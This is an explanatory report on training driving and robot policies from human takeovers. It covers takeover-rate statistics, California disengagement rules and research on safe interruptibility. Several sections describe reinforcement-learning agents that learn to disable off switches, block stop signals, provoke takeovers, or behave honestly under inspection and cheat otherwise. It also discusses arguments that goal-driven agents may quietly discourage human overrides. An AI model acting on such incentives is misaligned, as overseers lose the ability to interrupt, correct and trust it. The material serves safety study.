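| Deployed model | 70.9% | 40.8% | 42.6% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 75.3% | 38.8% | 63.8% |
| Direct optimisation of the scores | 77.3% | 36.7% | 70.2% |
| Ren and colleagues' method | 81.6% | 51.0% | 72.3% |

Imitating the recordings alone added 4.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for TakeAD and 3.7 in Gao and colleagues' first round. Copying takeovers therefore seems to give a modest but fairly consistent improvement. Correcting for late and unnecessary takeovers added another 6.3 points to the 4.4-point gain, or about 37 of the 587 scenes.

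There are two reasons to expect a smaller gain on the road. The other vehicles in the simulator follow their recorded paths and can't react to the car. The result is also sensitive to the method's settings, and success was only 75.9% with three shifted corrections instead of five. Since Ren and colleagues compared these settings on the same set of scenes, the best one may partly reflect the choice of scenes.

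### What companies say about their fleets

Wayve, the company behind the 2018 experiment, suggested at the time that a fleet might start at 95% of a human driver's quality, improve to 99% after a month of learning from takeovers, and be "super-human" after a few months (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?*). The experiment used a single car on 250 metres of private road, so it gave no real support for this forecast. Kendall and colleagues themselves expected the signal to weaken as takeovers became rarer.

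New Atlas reported in 2019 that Wayve's car on public roads learned by the same method, but according to Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019), its urban system learned only by imitating 30 hours of human driving. The company lists takeovers as a possible negative signal and corrections as possible examples to imitate, and says a robust system needs to learn from both demonstrations and mistakes. But it reports no test of whether takeovers improved the urban system.

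The papers on recorded takeovers provide better evidence. Researchers from the carmaker Changan worked on Ren and colleagues' study, and two researchers from the ride-hailing company Didi worked on DRARL. These studies show that companies collect takeovers and have trained experimental models on them, but not whether the companies have put those models in customers' cars or whether the cars then drove better.

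Tesla's public data can't separate the effect of training on takeovers from that of other software changes. Tesla's *Article 39* presents safety comparisons for FSD (Supervised), its driver-assistance system, but describes them as observational, not causal. According to Electrek, Tesla tracks the miles between disengagements but doesn't publish the figures.

Roth writes in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* that FSD version 14.3.2 added structured records of the reasons for disengagements. Such records could help engineers separate driving mistakes from unrelated takeovers more directly than DRARL does, but that doesn't mean Tesla trains on them.

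## Does a falling takeover rate show that a policy is safe?

A falling takeover rate is sometimes a sign that a policy is getting safer, and researchers and companies often present it as one. But the rate also depends on the supervisor and the route, and a policy trained to avoid takeovers can lower it without becoming less dangerous.

### Three rates from one log

A "takeover rate" can mean takeovers per mile, takeovers per trip (or per episode), or the share of steps under human control. Suppose a test car's log covers two weeks of driving at an average of 25 mph:

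| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 10 | 10 |
| Miles | 100 | 300 |
| Takeovers | 10 | 20 |
| Length of each takeover | 10 s | 30 s |
| Takeovers per 100 miles | 10 | 6.7 |
| Takeovers per trip | 1 | 2 |
| Share of steps under human control | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Takeovers per mile fell by a third, while the other two rates doubled. Trips were longer in the second week, so each gave more opportunity for a takeover, and the person kept control for longer after each one. All three rates are correct, and a company that publishes only one can choose the most flattering.

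None of these rates reflects how serious a takeover was. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a Pony.ai test car whose automated system shut down in 2021 because of rounding errors. Within 2.5 seconds, the car hit a street sign. This counts as one disengagement, the same as a safety driver's precautionary touch on the brake.

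### How the supervisor changes the rate

Leaving aside takeovers that have nothing to do with the car's driving, the rate is a product:

takeovers per mile = troubles per mile × share of troubles to which the supervisor reacts

Only the number of troubles per mile describes the policy. Suppose a supervisor watches the same unchanged policy for several months and comes to trust it:

| | At first | Later |
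|---|---|---|
| Troubles per 1,000 miles | 20 | 20 |
| Share to which the supervisor reacts | 90% | 45% |
| Takeovers per 1,000 miles | 18 | 9 |
| Troubles without a takeover per 1,000 miles | 2 | 11 |

The takeover rate has halved, as it would have if the policy had gotten into trouble half as often and the supervisor had stayed alert. But if one in ten problems without a takeover ends in a crash, the supervised car's crash rate has risen from 0.2 to 1.1 per 1,000 miles.

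The supervisor's trust is likely to grow because the car is improving. If troubles fall from 20 to 10 while the share the supervisor reacts to falls from 90% to 60%, takeovers drop from 18 to 6. Judged by its takeover rate, the policy looks three times as good, but it is only twice as good. The number of troubles without a takeover has doubled, from 2 to 4.

Attention tends to decline during supervision. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising a partly automated car can cause attention fatigue and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The warning is about ordinary car owners, and trained safety drivers may do better.

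Human takeovers also become rarer when software does the supervisor's work. The *UniIntervene++* experiments included AutoSERL, which uses a single demonstration to guide a robot arm and help it recover from failures. Compared with HIL-SERL, it cut the share of training steps under human control from 54% to 14%, but the trained policies' success rate fell from 84% to 74%. In the tube-insertion task, people controlled only 0.1% of AutoSERL's training steps, but the resulting policy failed one test in five.

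### What a clean record can prove

Even with a perfectly attentive supervisor, a long drive without a takeover proves less than it seems to. If an event has probability p in each mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 miles without a takeover, the true rate could still be as high as one takeover every 3,300 miles. By the same calculation, the 2018 car that drove 250 metres without a takeover could have needed one every 83 metres.

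*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used this calculation to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The table applies the same calculation to the report's figures for American drivers in 2013.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a single event |
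|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The required distance has hardly changed since. In 2024, 39,345 people died on American roads over about 3.3 trillion miles, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the requirement would be about 250 million miles without a death.

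Real fleets also have crashes, and measuring a rate takes much more driving than ruling one out. Estimating a rate to within a fraction δ at 95% confidence takes about (1.96/δ)² events, or 96 for a precision of 20%. At the 2013 death rate for human driving, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A safer fleet would need even longer because it would have fewer deaths per mile.

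Takeovers are much more common than crashes, so their rate is easier to measure, but it is hard to convert into a crash rate. If one takeover in 100 prevents a crash, 10,000 miles without a takeover show only that the car would crash at most once every 330,000 miles on its own. Human drivers had a reported crash about every 530,000 miles, so even this record wouldn't show that the car is as safe as they are. The "one in 100" is also a guess, because nobody sees what would have happened without the takeover. Companies can simulate that outcome, but the result depends on the simulator.

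The rule also assumes that every mile is alike and that the policy stays the same. A million miles on empty motorways are weak evidence of safety in a city centre, and strictly speaking, each software update restarts the count.

### California's disengagement reports

The best-known public record of takeovers comes from California. Since 2014, the state has required companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements every year. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

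The legal definition of a disengagement, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered cases in which the technology failed or safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. A takeover to park for lunch did not have to be reported. The Robot Report notes that the state let each company decide whether safety had required a takeover. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) concludes that different teams report different things.

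Suppose a company's drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles, and only five of those takeovers were necessary for safety. The company can report one disengagement every 1,000 miles or one every 20,000, depending on whether it counts all of them or only those five. Even the California DMV has described the reporting rule inconsistently. Its 2026 *Final Statement of Reasons* says companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is much broader than the legal definition.

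Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, advertised one "reportable" disengagement per 28,520 miles in 2020 and none in the last three months of that year. But Cruise and Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, have both called disengagement reports misleading, according to The Robot Report. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked the person into its path, and California withdrew the company's driverless permits. Cruise's software had changed over those three years, so the crash doesn't show that the 2020 numbers were wrong, but it does show that an old disengagement rate is weak evidence that a later driverless service is safe.

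The DMV says the disengagement reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Changes in a single company's rate are also hard to interpret. Nuro drove 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 but 646 in 2025, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. Its software may have got worse, but the company may also have tested on harder routes or told its drivers to step in sooner.

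The reports also leave out a lot of driving. They exclude simulation, private roads, other states and systems that need constant human supervision. Tesla reported no test miles in California for the sixth year in a row (Goytia, 2026, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*), although its customers use a supervised system on public roads. Commercial services don't have to report disengagements either, so the reports probably omit most of the 61.5 million miles Waymo drove in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

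On April 28, 2026, California adopted rules that abolish the disengagement reports. The DMV's stated reason is that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* instead requires companies that test with a safety driver to report each month every takeover that responds to a relevant system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. They must report such a takeover even if a simulation predicts that nothing would have happened without it. This duty begins 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on adoption.

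The new definition still leaves room for judgement. If a safety driver brakes because the car is passing too close to a cyclist, the company has to decide whether the system failed or the driver was being careful. And if the driver doesn't react, there is no takeover to report.

Other parts of the new rules depend less on the driver. During testing, companies must report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts as hard if it exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s. Companies must also report crashes, miles driven and when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane. Waymo cars got stuck during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, a failure that counts of crashes and safety driver takeovers would not record.

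The rules may not last in their current form. The law firm Covington reports in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the Teamsters union has vowed to challenge the rules in court and that state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

### Crashes without a supervisor

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so its crashes reflect how well the system drives without a safety driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study covering July 2021 to December 2024, is the best independent comparison with human drivers.

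The main difficulty is that companies had to report almost any contact with another object, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers removed duplicates from 1,692 federal reports, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, and two with missing descriptions. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 22% of them.

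If a supervisor took over at the last moment to avoid a crash and failed, the researchers still counted it as a crash during automated driving. Otherwise, a late takeover could have removed the crash from the automated system's record.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to Smart Cities Dive. The rate was therefore 68% lower, and for crashes with injuries it was 81% lower. The advantage varied by city:

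| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |

With 64 crashes, chance could shift the overall rate by about 25% either way, which would still leave it well below the human rate. The researchers may also have misjudged which crashes to count, but they would have had to miss about 140 more to erase the difference. Waymo's own analysis of 56.7 million miles found 79% fewer injury crashes, as reported in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The two studies aren't fully independent, because they cover some of the same driving and both rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

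This is much stronger evidence of safety than any takeover rate, but it doesn't establish how often fatal crashes would occur. The federal data for the period contained none. With 50 million miles driven, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is five times the human death rate.

The result also cannot be extended to other companies. The researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but neither company published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

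Crash data also accumulates slowly. Nuro's 244 disengagements in 2025 are enough to measure its disengagement rate to within about 13%. Over the same 157,561 miles, a car as safe as Waymo's would average 0.2 crashes. So a developer who needs to know this month whether an update helped has little choice but to use takeovers or simulations.

### When the measure is also the target

The methods in this report train policies to avoid takeovers, which makes the takeover rate harder to trust as a measure of safety. H-DSAC, the method from *From Learning to Mastery*, is explicitly designed to imitate the driver while minimising the need for takeovers. A falling rate during training shows that the algorithm is working as designed, but not that the car has become safer.

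Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in two ways:

| Way of passing | Takeovers per 100 passes | Collisions per 100,000 passes without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gap, jerky steering | 20 | 1 |
| Narrow gap, smooth steering | 5 | 5 |

The wide pass is safer, but its jerky steering alarms the supervisor. With RLIF's penalty of −1 per takeover, the wide pass has an expected reward of −0.20 and the narrow one −0.05, so the car learns to pass closely. Its takeover rate falls by three quarters while the risk of a collision rises fivefold. Training favours any behaviour the supervisor doesn't object to, including behaviour whose danger the supervisor doesn't notice.

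These numbers are invented, but the Road Runner agent exploited the Blocker's blind spot in much the same way.

Choosing between finished policies has a similar effect, even if training never used takeovers. Suppose a company tests ten versions for 1,000 miles each, all with a true rate of 10 takeovers per 1,000 miles. By chance, the best version will typically have only five or six. If the company releases that version and quotes its result, it will report that takeovers fell by almost half when the true rate hasn't changed. A new test of the chosen version would remove this error, but not the one caused by the supervisor's blind spots.

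California's new measures could become targets too. A car trained to avoid reportable braking could learn to brake at 4.9 m/s², just below the threshold, even when it should brake harder.

### Checks that don't rely on takeovers

The most direct check is to test the policy without a supervisor. This is easy with a robot arm that can fail safely. UniIntervene++ does it during training. It regularly runs the arm for a period without automated help, and measures how far the arm advances compared with a demonstration and how far it strays from the demonstrated path. Several good results in a row lengthen the next period, and straying too far shortens it. A person can still take over, which ends the test early.

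For cars, unsupervised tests have to start in simulation or on closed tracks. California then requires companies to test light vehicles with a safety driver and then without one, for at least 100,000 miles in total, before they can offer a driverless service. Even if all those miles were driverless and crash-free, they would only show that the car crashes less than once every 33,000 miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had a police-reported crash about every 246,000 miles. Testing for the minimum distance can therefore reveal a very bad system, but it can't show that a good one matches human drivers. California also requires a documented safety case.

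Crash counts by independent researchers are the best check on safety once a service is running. The researchers need mileage from every company, which California now requires. They also need consistent crash reports, because Teoh and colleagues say that reading every description by hand won't be feasible as fleets grow.

A blind review can measure how much the supervisor misses. Reviewers watch randomly chosen recordings that stop before any takeover, so they can't tell where the supervisor stepped in, and they mark every trouble they see. In the earlier example with the trusting supervisor, they would find the 9 troubles per 1,000 miles that led to a takeover and 11 more that didn't. The supervisor therefore reacted to 9 of 20 troubles, or 45%, and the apparent improvement disappears.

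Estimating the number of missed troubles to within 20% would again take about 96 of them. At 11 per 1,000 miles, that means reviewing about 8,700 miles, or 350 hours of driving at 25 mph. A company with a test fleet can review that much for major software versions. Reviewers can overlook dangers too, particularly those outside the cameras' view. If the company trains on the reviewers' marks, it has to keep some recordings separate for testing.

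## Does learning from takeovers conflict with safe interruptibility?

Most of the methods above use takeovers to change what an agent prefers. Safe interruptibility has the opposite aim, which is to let a person stop an agent as often as necessary without changing which policy it learns to prefer. The worry is that an agent that loses reward whenever somebody stops it may learn to keep people from stopping it.

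### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for taking a short route and 0.6 for taking a long one. On half of its trips along the short route, a person parks it and it gets 0 instead. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses the same numbers for a warehouse robot that a person has to shut down and carry indoors when it rains.

A learner that counts the interrupted trips values the short route at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so it switches to the long route. A learner that ignores them values the short route at 1 and keeps using it.

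Suppose the robot can also block its radio receiver, so that nobody can park it. Blocking it takes some time, which lowers the reward for the short route to 0.9. For the learner that counts interrupted trips, blocking the receiver is the best of the three options. The other learner gains nothing by blocking it, because 0.9 is less than 1.

The robot can learn to prevent interruptions without an instinct for self-preservation. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that it doesn't even need to know that a stop button exists. It might lock a door while exploring, accidentally keep the operator out and collect more reward than usual. Ordinary reinforcement learning would then make it more likely to lock the door again.

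### The formal definition

In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, an interruption replaces the agent's policy with another one for a while, so both parking the robot and taking over its steering count. The agent's behaviour becomes

π_int(a|s) = θ_t I(s) π_stop(a|s) + (1 − θ_t I(s)) π(a|s)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_stop is the policy that replaces it during an interruption. I(s) is 1 when the conditions for an interruption are met, for example because the operator has sent a signal, and θ_t is the probability that the interruption then happens.

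The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_stop, there is some sequence θ_t rising to 1 for which

V\*(h_t) − V_π(h_t) → 0

where h_t is everything that has happened up to time t, interruptions included. V\* is the expected return of the best policy from then on and V_π that of the agent's policy, both calculated as if nobody will ever interrupt again. (A weaker version requires the gap to vanish only on average over time.) The agent therefore has to learn, from interrupted experience, how to act well without interruptions. A robot that settles on the long route fails, because its gap stays at 0.4.

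Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward function. This assumption matters a great deal later on.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning is the TD rule from the first section, which values the next state by its best action. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the action that was actually executed next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

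The short route has two steps, entering it and continuing to the end. Once the robot is on the route, continuing earns 1 and parking earns 0. Without discounting, Q-learning assigns entering a value of 1, the larger of the two rewards. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken and assigns it 0.5.

Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible with a small change. In their Safe Sarsa, the update uses an action a′ drawn from the agent's own policy, even if a person then makes the robot do something else.

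All of this depends on how the software records a parked trip. If it stores the action the robot proposed, "continue", together with the reward of 0, then continuing itself seems to fail half the time, and Q-learning also makes the robot switch:

| Algorithm | Action recorded when the person parks the robot | Value of continuing | Value of entering | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Park | 1 | 1 | Short |
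| Safe Sarsa | Park | 1 | 1 | Short |
| Sarsa | Park | 1 | 0.5 | Long |
| Q-learning | Continue | 0.5 | 0.5 | Long |

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls the Q-learning approach "ignorance", because the agent behaves as if it will always be free to act optimally in the future.

### The price of continued exploration

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. They also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If a person stops the robot at the same corner every time, it never learns what lies beyond, so θ_t has to start below 1.

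One schedule that works is to explore at random with probability 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, and to allow the interruption with probability 1 − 1/√n. With two available actions, the chance of trying each one is then at least 1/(2n). The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + … grows without limit, so the agent tries each action infinitely many times.

On the hundredth visit, however, this robot ignores one stop command in ten, and on the ten-thousandth it still ignores one in a hundred. That may be tolerable when the problem is rain, but not when it is a pedestrian. If every takeover succeeds instead, the guarantee holds only where the supervisor sometimes lets the agent continue.

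EGPO is also off-policy, yet its agent learned to provoke takeovers when nothing limited them. The theorem doesn't cover this case because EGPO uses neural networks and its guardian blocked the same kinds of action every time.

Orseau and Armstrong extend the weaker guarantee to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They leave open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy can be made safe in this way. They also mention scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every day. The robot should not resist these, but it should anticipate them so that it can put down what it is carrying first.

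### The off-switch test in a grid world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests the problem in a small grid. An agent walks to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its path crosses a tile that interrupts it half the time, holding it there until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button elsewhere in the grid disables the interruption.

According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test for language-model agents, the direct path takes 8 steps and earns 42 if uninterrupted. The detour by the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An interrupted episode earns −100, so the direct path averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29. An agent that maximises its actual reward should therefore press the button.

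A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's software so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on the agent instead of the one the agent had proposed. Which of these two actions is recorded also determines which route in the table above applies.

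Another of their tests favours the opposite kind of learner, because an algorithm that disregards a person's interference also disregards damage the agent does to itself. On the way to a goal worth 50 points, the agent can drink some whisky for an extra 5 points, after which 90% of its moves are random. Rainbow drank it, because its values are calculated as if the agent will walk straight to the goal afterwards. A version of Rainbow that used Sarsa's update rule learned to avoid the whisky.

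### What decides whether an algorithm adapts

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether an algorithm is safe to interrupt depends on which next action its update assumes, not on whether it is off-policy or on-policy. Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, is on-policy but ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action in its update and adapts to interruptions. Evolution strategies, which try many policies and keep those with the highest total reward, adapt even more thoroughly.

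They compared the four algorithms on simplified versions of both grid tests and on a new test about oversight. In the new test, the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and can do either honestly or cheat. Honest work earns 2 points in the real task and 0 in the simulated one, while cheating earns 3 and 1. Before a real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the policy cheats in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. One time in ten, the agent gets the task it didn't choose. The average scores below follow from these rules.

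| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour in the oversight test | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Picks the real task, cheats everywhere, always gets caught | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | The same | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Picks the simulation and cheats there | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Honest in simulation, cheats in reality | 2.7 |

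An honest agent would average 1.8. The agent that learned to pass the inspection and then cheat scored best. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended in the same behaviour. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents with the worst scores arguably preferable, because their open cheating shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

Many robot systems are close to Virtual Sarsa in how they compute their targets. SAC, TD3 and RLPD all use the action their own policy would choose next. HIL-SERL stores the executed action and takes its reward from a success classifier, so in theory it is fairly close to Orseau and Armstrong's method.

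### Adding a takeover penalty

With RLIF's penalty of −1, even Q-learning switches to the long route. The penalty falls on the agent's last step before the takeover, here entering the short route. Q-learning can disregard what happens while the person is in control, but not a reward attached to one of the agent's own actions. The penalty applies on half the trips, so Q-learning now values entering at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Any penalty above 0.8 would cause the same switch.

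| Learner | Short route | Long route | Block the receiver, then short route | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregards interrupted trips | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Short route |
| Counts interrupted trips | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Block |
| Disregards them, with a penalty of 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Block |
| Counts them, with a penalty of 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Block |

The penalty therefore brings back the incentive that Q-learning avoided. If the robot cannot interfere with the receiver, it takes the long route, which may be what its supervisor wanted.

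### Which route is right depends on the reason

Suppose the short route crosses a yard where forklifts reverse, and the person parks the robot whenever a forklift is coming. Without the person, those trips would have ended in a collision, which loses 5 points. The short route is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, and the robot should take the long one. The learner that disregards interruptions still values the short route at 1, because the person prevented every collision it could have learned from.

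The learner that counts interrupted trips picks the right route, but only by luck. If the long route were worth 0.4 instead of 0.6, the robot would choose the short one, valued at 0.5, and hit forklifts once the person had left. A penalty of 1 for each takeover would lower the short route's value to 0, so the robot would avoid it.

Now suppose the supervisor parks the robot because a cleaning crew needs the yard. While the cleaning continues, switching to the long route makes some sense, since it earns a reward of 0.6 per trip and the short route earns only 0.5. But the supervisor only wanted the yard cleaned and had no objection to the short route. Once the cleaning is over, the short route earns 1 on every trip, and the learner that disregards interruptions is right to prefer it.

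The recorded trips, stops and rewards are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can distinguish the two cases without information about why the person stepped in.

The case for learning from takeovers begins by disputing Orseau and Armstrong's assumption that the reward is correct. People supervise learning cars because nobody has managed to write a correct reward. A reward for arriving quickly may not account for forklifts, and then takeovers are the agent's only evidence that it should avoid them. An agent that ignores this evidence stays dangerous however long it trains, so it will always need someone ready to stop it. As the supervisor's attention fades, the agent causes the kinds of accidents that earlier takeovers prevented.

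A penalty on takeovers rewards anything that makes them less likely, not just better driving, and this is the case for leaving preferences alone. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two other ways an agent can reduce takeovers. It can steer towards situations where oversight is weak, for instance by disabling a switch or staying out of sight, or it can make its policy look acceptable to the overseer. Pronovost and colleagues describe a geometry with a similar consequence. If some policy avoids all stops, policies that minimise stops never take an action that leads to an unavoidable stop, even if nobody objects to the action.

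A capable agent might find such options without any penalty. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that if an agent regards its goal as settled, the human power to override it is always a disadvantage, whatever the goal is. A goal of protecting people's welfare would stop the agent from harming them, but it could still quietly arrange matters so that they never use their override. Clark describes this as an incentive and does not predict that agents will act on it. How far it applies to current systems is an open question.

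A robot arm that can only move its gripper has few such options, so the forklift problem is more pressing for the systems in the earlier sections. Evasion becomes a greater concern as agents gain more ways to affect their supervisors. It would also make teaching through takeovers harder, since supervisors can't correct behavior they don't see.

Safe interruptibility also forbids seeking interruptions, which would rule out the provoked takeovers described earlier. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down. A less extreme case is a car that asks for help before a junction it can't handle.

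### Deferring because the human may know better

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that has a reason to accept being stopped. The robot tries to maximise the person's utility but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, which is worth an unknown amount U, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it act or switch it off.

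Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth +1 and a 30% chance of being worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.7 on average if the person always decides correctly, because they stop the plan exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad.

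People make mistakes, and the robot's willingness to wait then depends on how sure it is:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 46% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The unsure robot defers to almost anyone who does better than a coin toss, while the confident one overrules a person who errs one time in thirty. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting exactly:

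Δ = σ² E[π_H′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π_H(U) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, and π_H′ is how fast that probability rises with the plan's true value. P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would lose if people pressed the switch at random, and the other term is what it gains because their presses are not random.

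In this game a takeover gives the robot information about what the person wants, so the robot can learn from it and still has no reason to prevent it. But the robot's incentive to defer shrinks as its uncertainty (σ²) falls, so every takeover that teaches it something also weakens that incentive.

A stop unrelated to the plan's value, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to lightning, gives the robot no reason to wait. Stopping the robot for the cleaning crew would count as informative, since U includes everything the person cares about. But the game has only one round, so it doesn't determine what the robot should conclude about the route tomorrow.

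### Objections to the off-switch game

Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. It is harder to decide which other people a robot shouldn't defer to, and the robot would make that decision itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people are only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

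Programmers may also get the robot's uncertainty wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which the robot loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command because of an error in the set of reward functions it considers. If none of those functions depends on forklifts, for example, the robot can't infer that forklifts are why people stop it in the yard, however often they do so. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on one small, verified module rather than on the whole model of human values being correct.

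The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that robots with private information may rationally disregard their supervisors. More communication never lowers the payoff the two can expect together, but letting them exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less often. *Human Control* (2023) proves that agents of this type shut down when they should if four conditions hold, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person observes. Both of these can fail in a car, because a tired safety driver may take over unnecessarily and the car may not know what the driver sees.

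Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another gap in their model, which is that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about its goal. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn about its goal from them and then decide for itself. Designers also can't simply make the robot as unsure of its goal as possible, because too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

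### Ways to have both

The simplest design records the person's action as the executed one and gives no penalty. Leike and colleagues tested this, as did Langlois and Everitt, and in their grid worlds it removed the incentive to disable the switch. However, the agent no longer learns the lesson about the forklifts. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can choose case by case, recording interruptions as replaced actions and treating self-inflicted damage as part of the environment, which would let Q-learning pass both grid tests.

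Deleting the interrupted steps is a variation on this. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) does this when several agents learn side by side and interrupting one disturbs what the others learn. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories can itself introduce bias. If the person parks only robots with heavy loads, the remaining trips show how the short route works with light loads.

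*Enter the Matrix* proposes letting the robot finish its trip in a simulation. When the person parks it, its sensors and motors switch to a virtual copy of the yard, where it continues to earn reward, so it loses nothing by being stopped. If the simulation includes forklifts, the robot could also learn that the short route is dangerous, which no other design here achieves without a penalty. The approach requires a simulator that can replace the real yard at any moment, and the demonstration used only a simple grid world.

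WHIRL uses its takeover predictions only to choose the current action, not to compute the reward, which limits the incentive to block takeovers but doesn't remove it. With WHIRL's weights and the rewards in the example, a 50% chance of a takeover lowers the short route's score from 1 to 0.92, just above the 0.9 for blocking the receiver. If the person took over on four trips out of five, the short route would score 0.87 and blocking would score higher. Yin and colleagues measured task success and human effort, but not whether the robot would interfere with its supervisor's controls.

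Separate controls for teaching and stopping would show the robot why the person intervened. One would mean "that was wrong" and add a penalty or a label, while the other would mean "stop" and not affect what the robot learns. With a penalty of 1, the forklift stops would move the robot to the long route, but the cleaning stops would not. Kendall and colleagues used a version of this in their 2018 car, where the safety driver could undo an episode after an unrelated takeover. In WHIRL's final tests, the pedal that had supplied the training labels was switched off, and the operator kept only an emergency stop.

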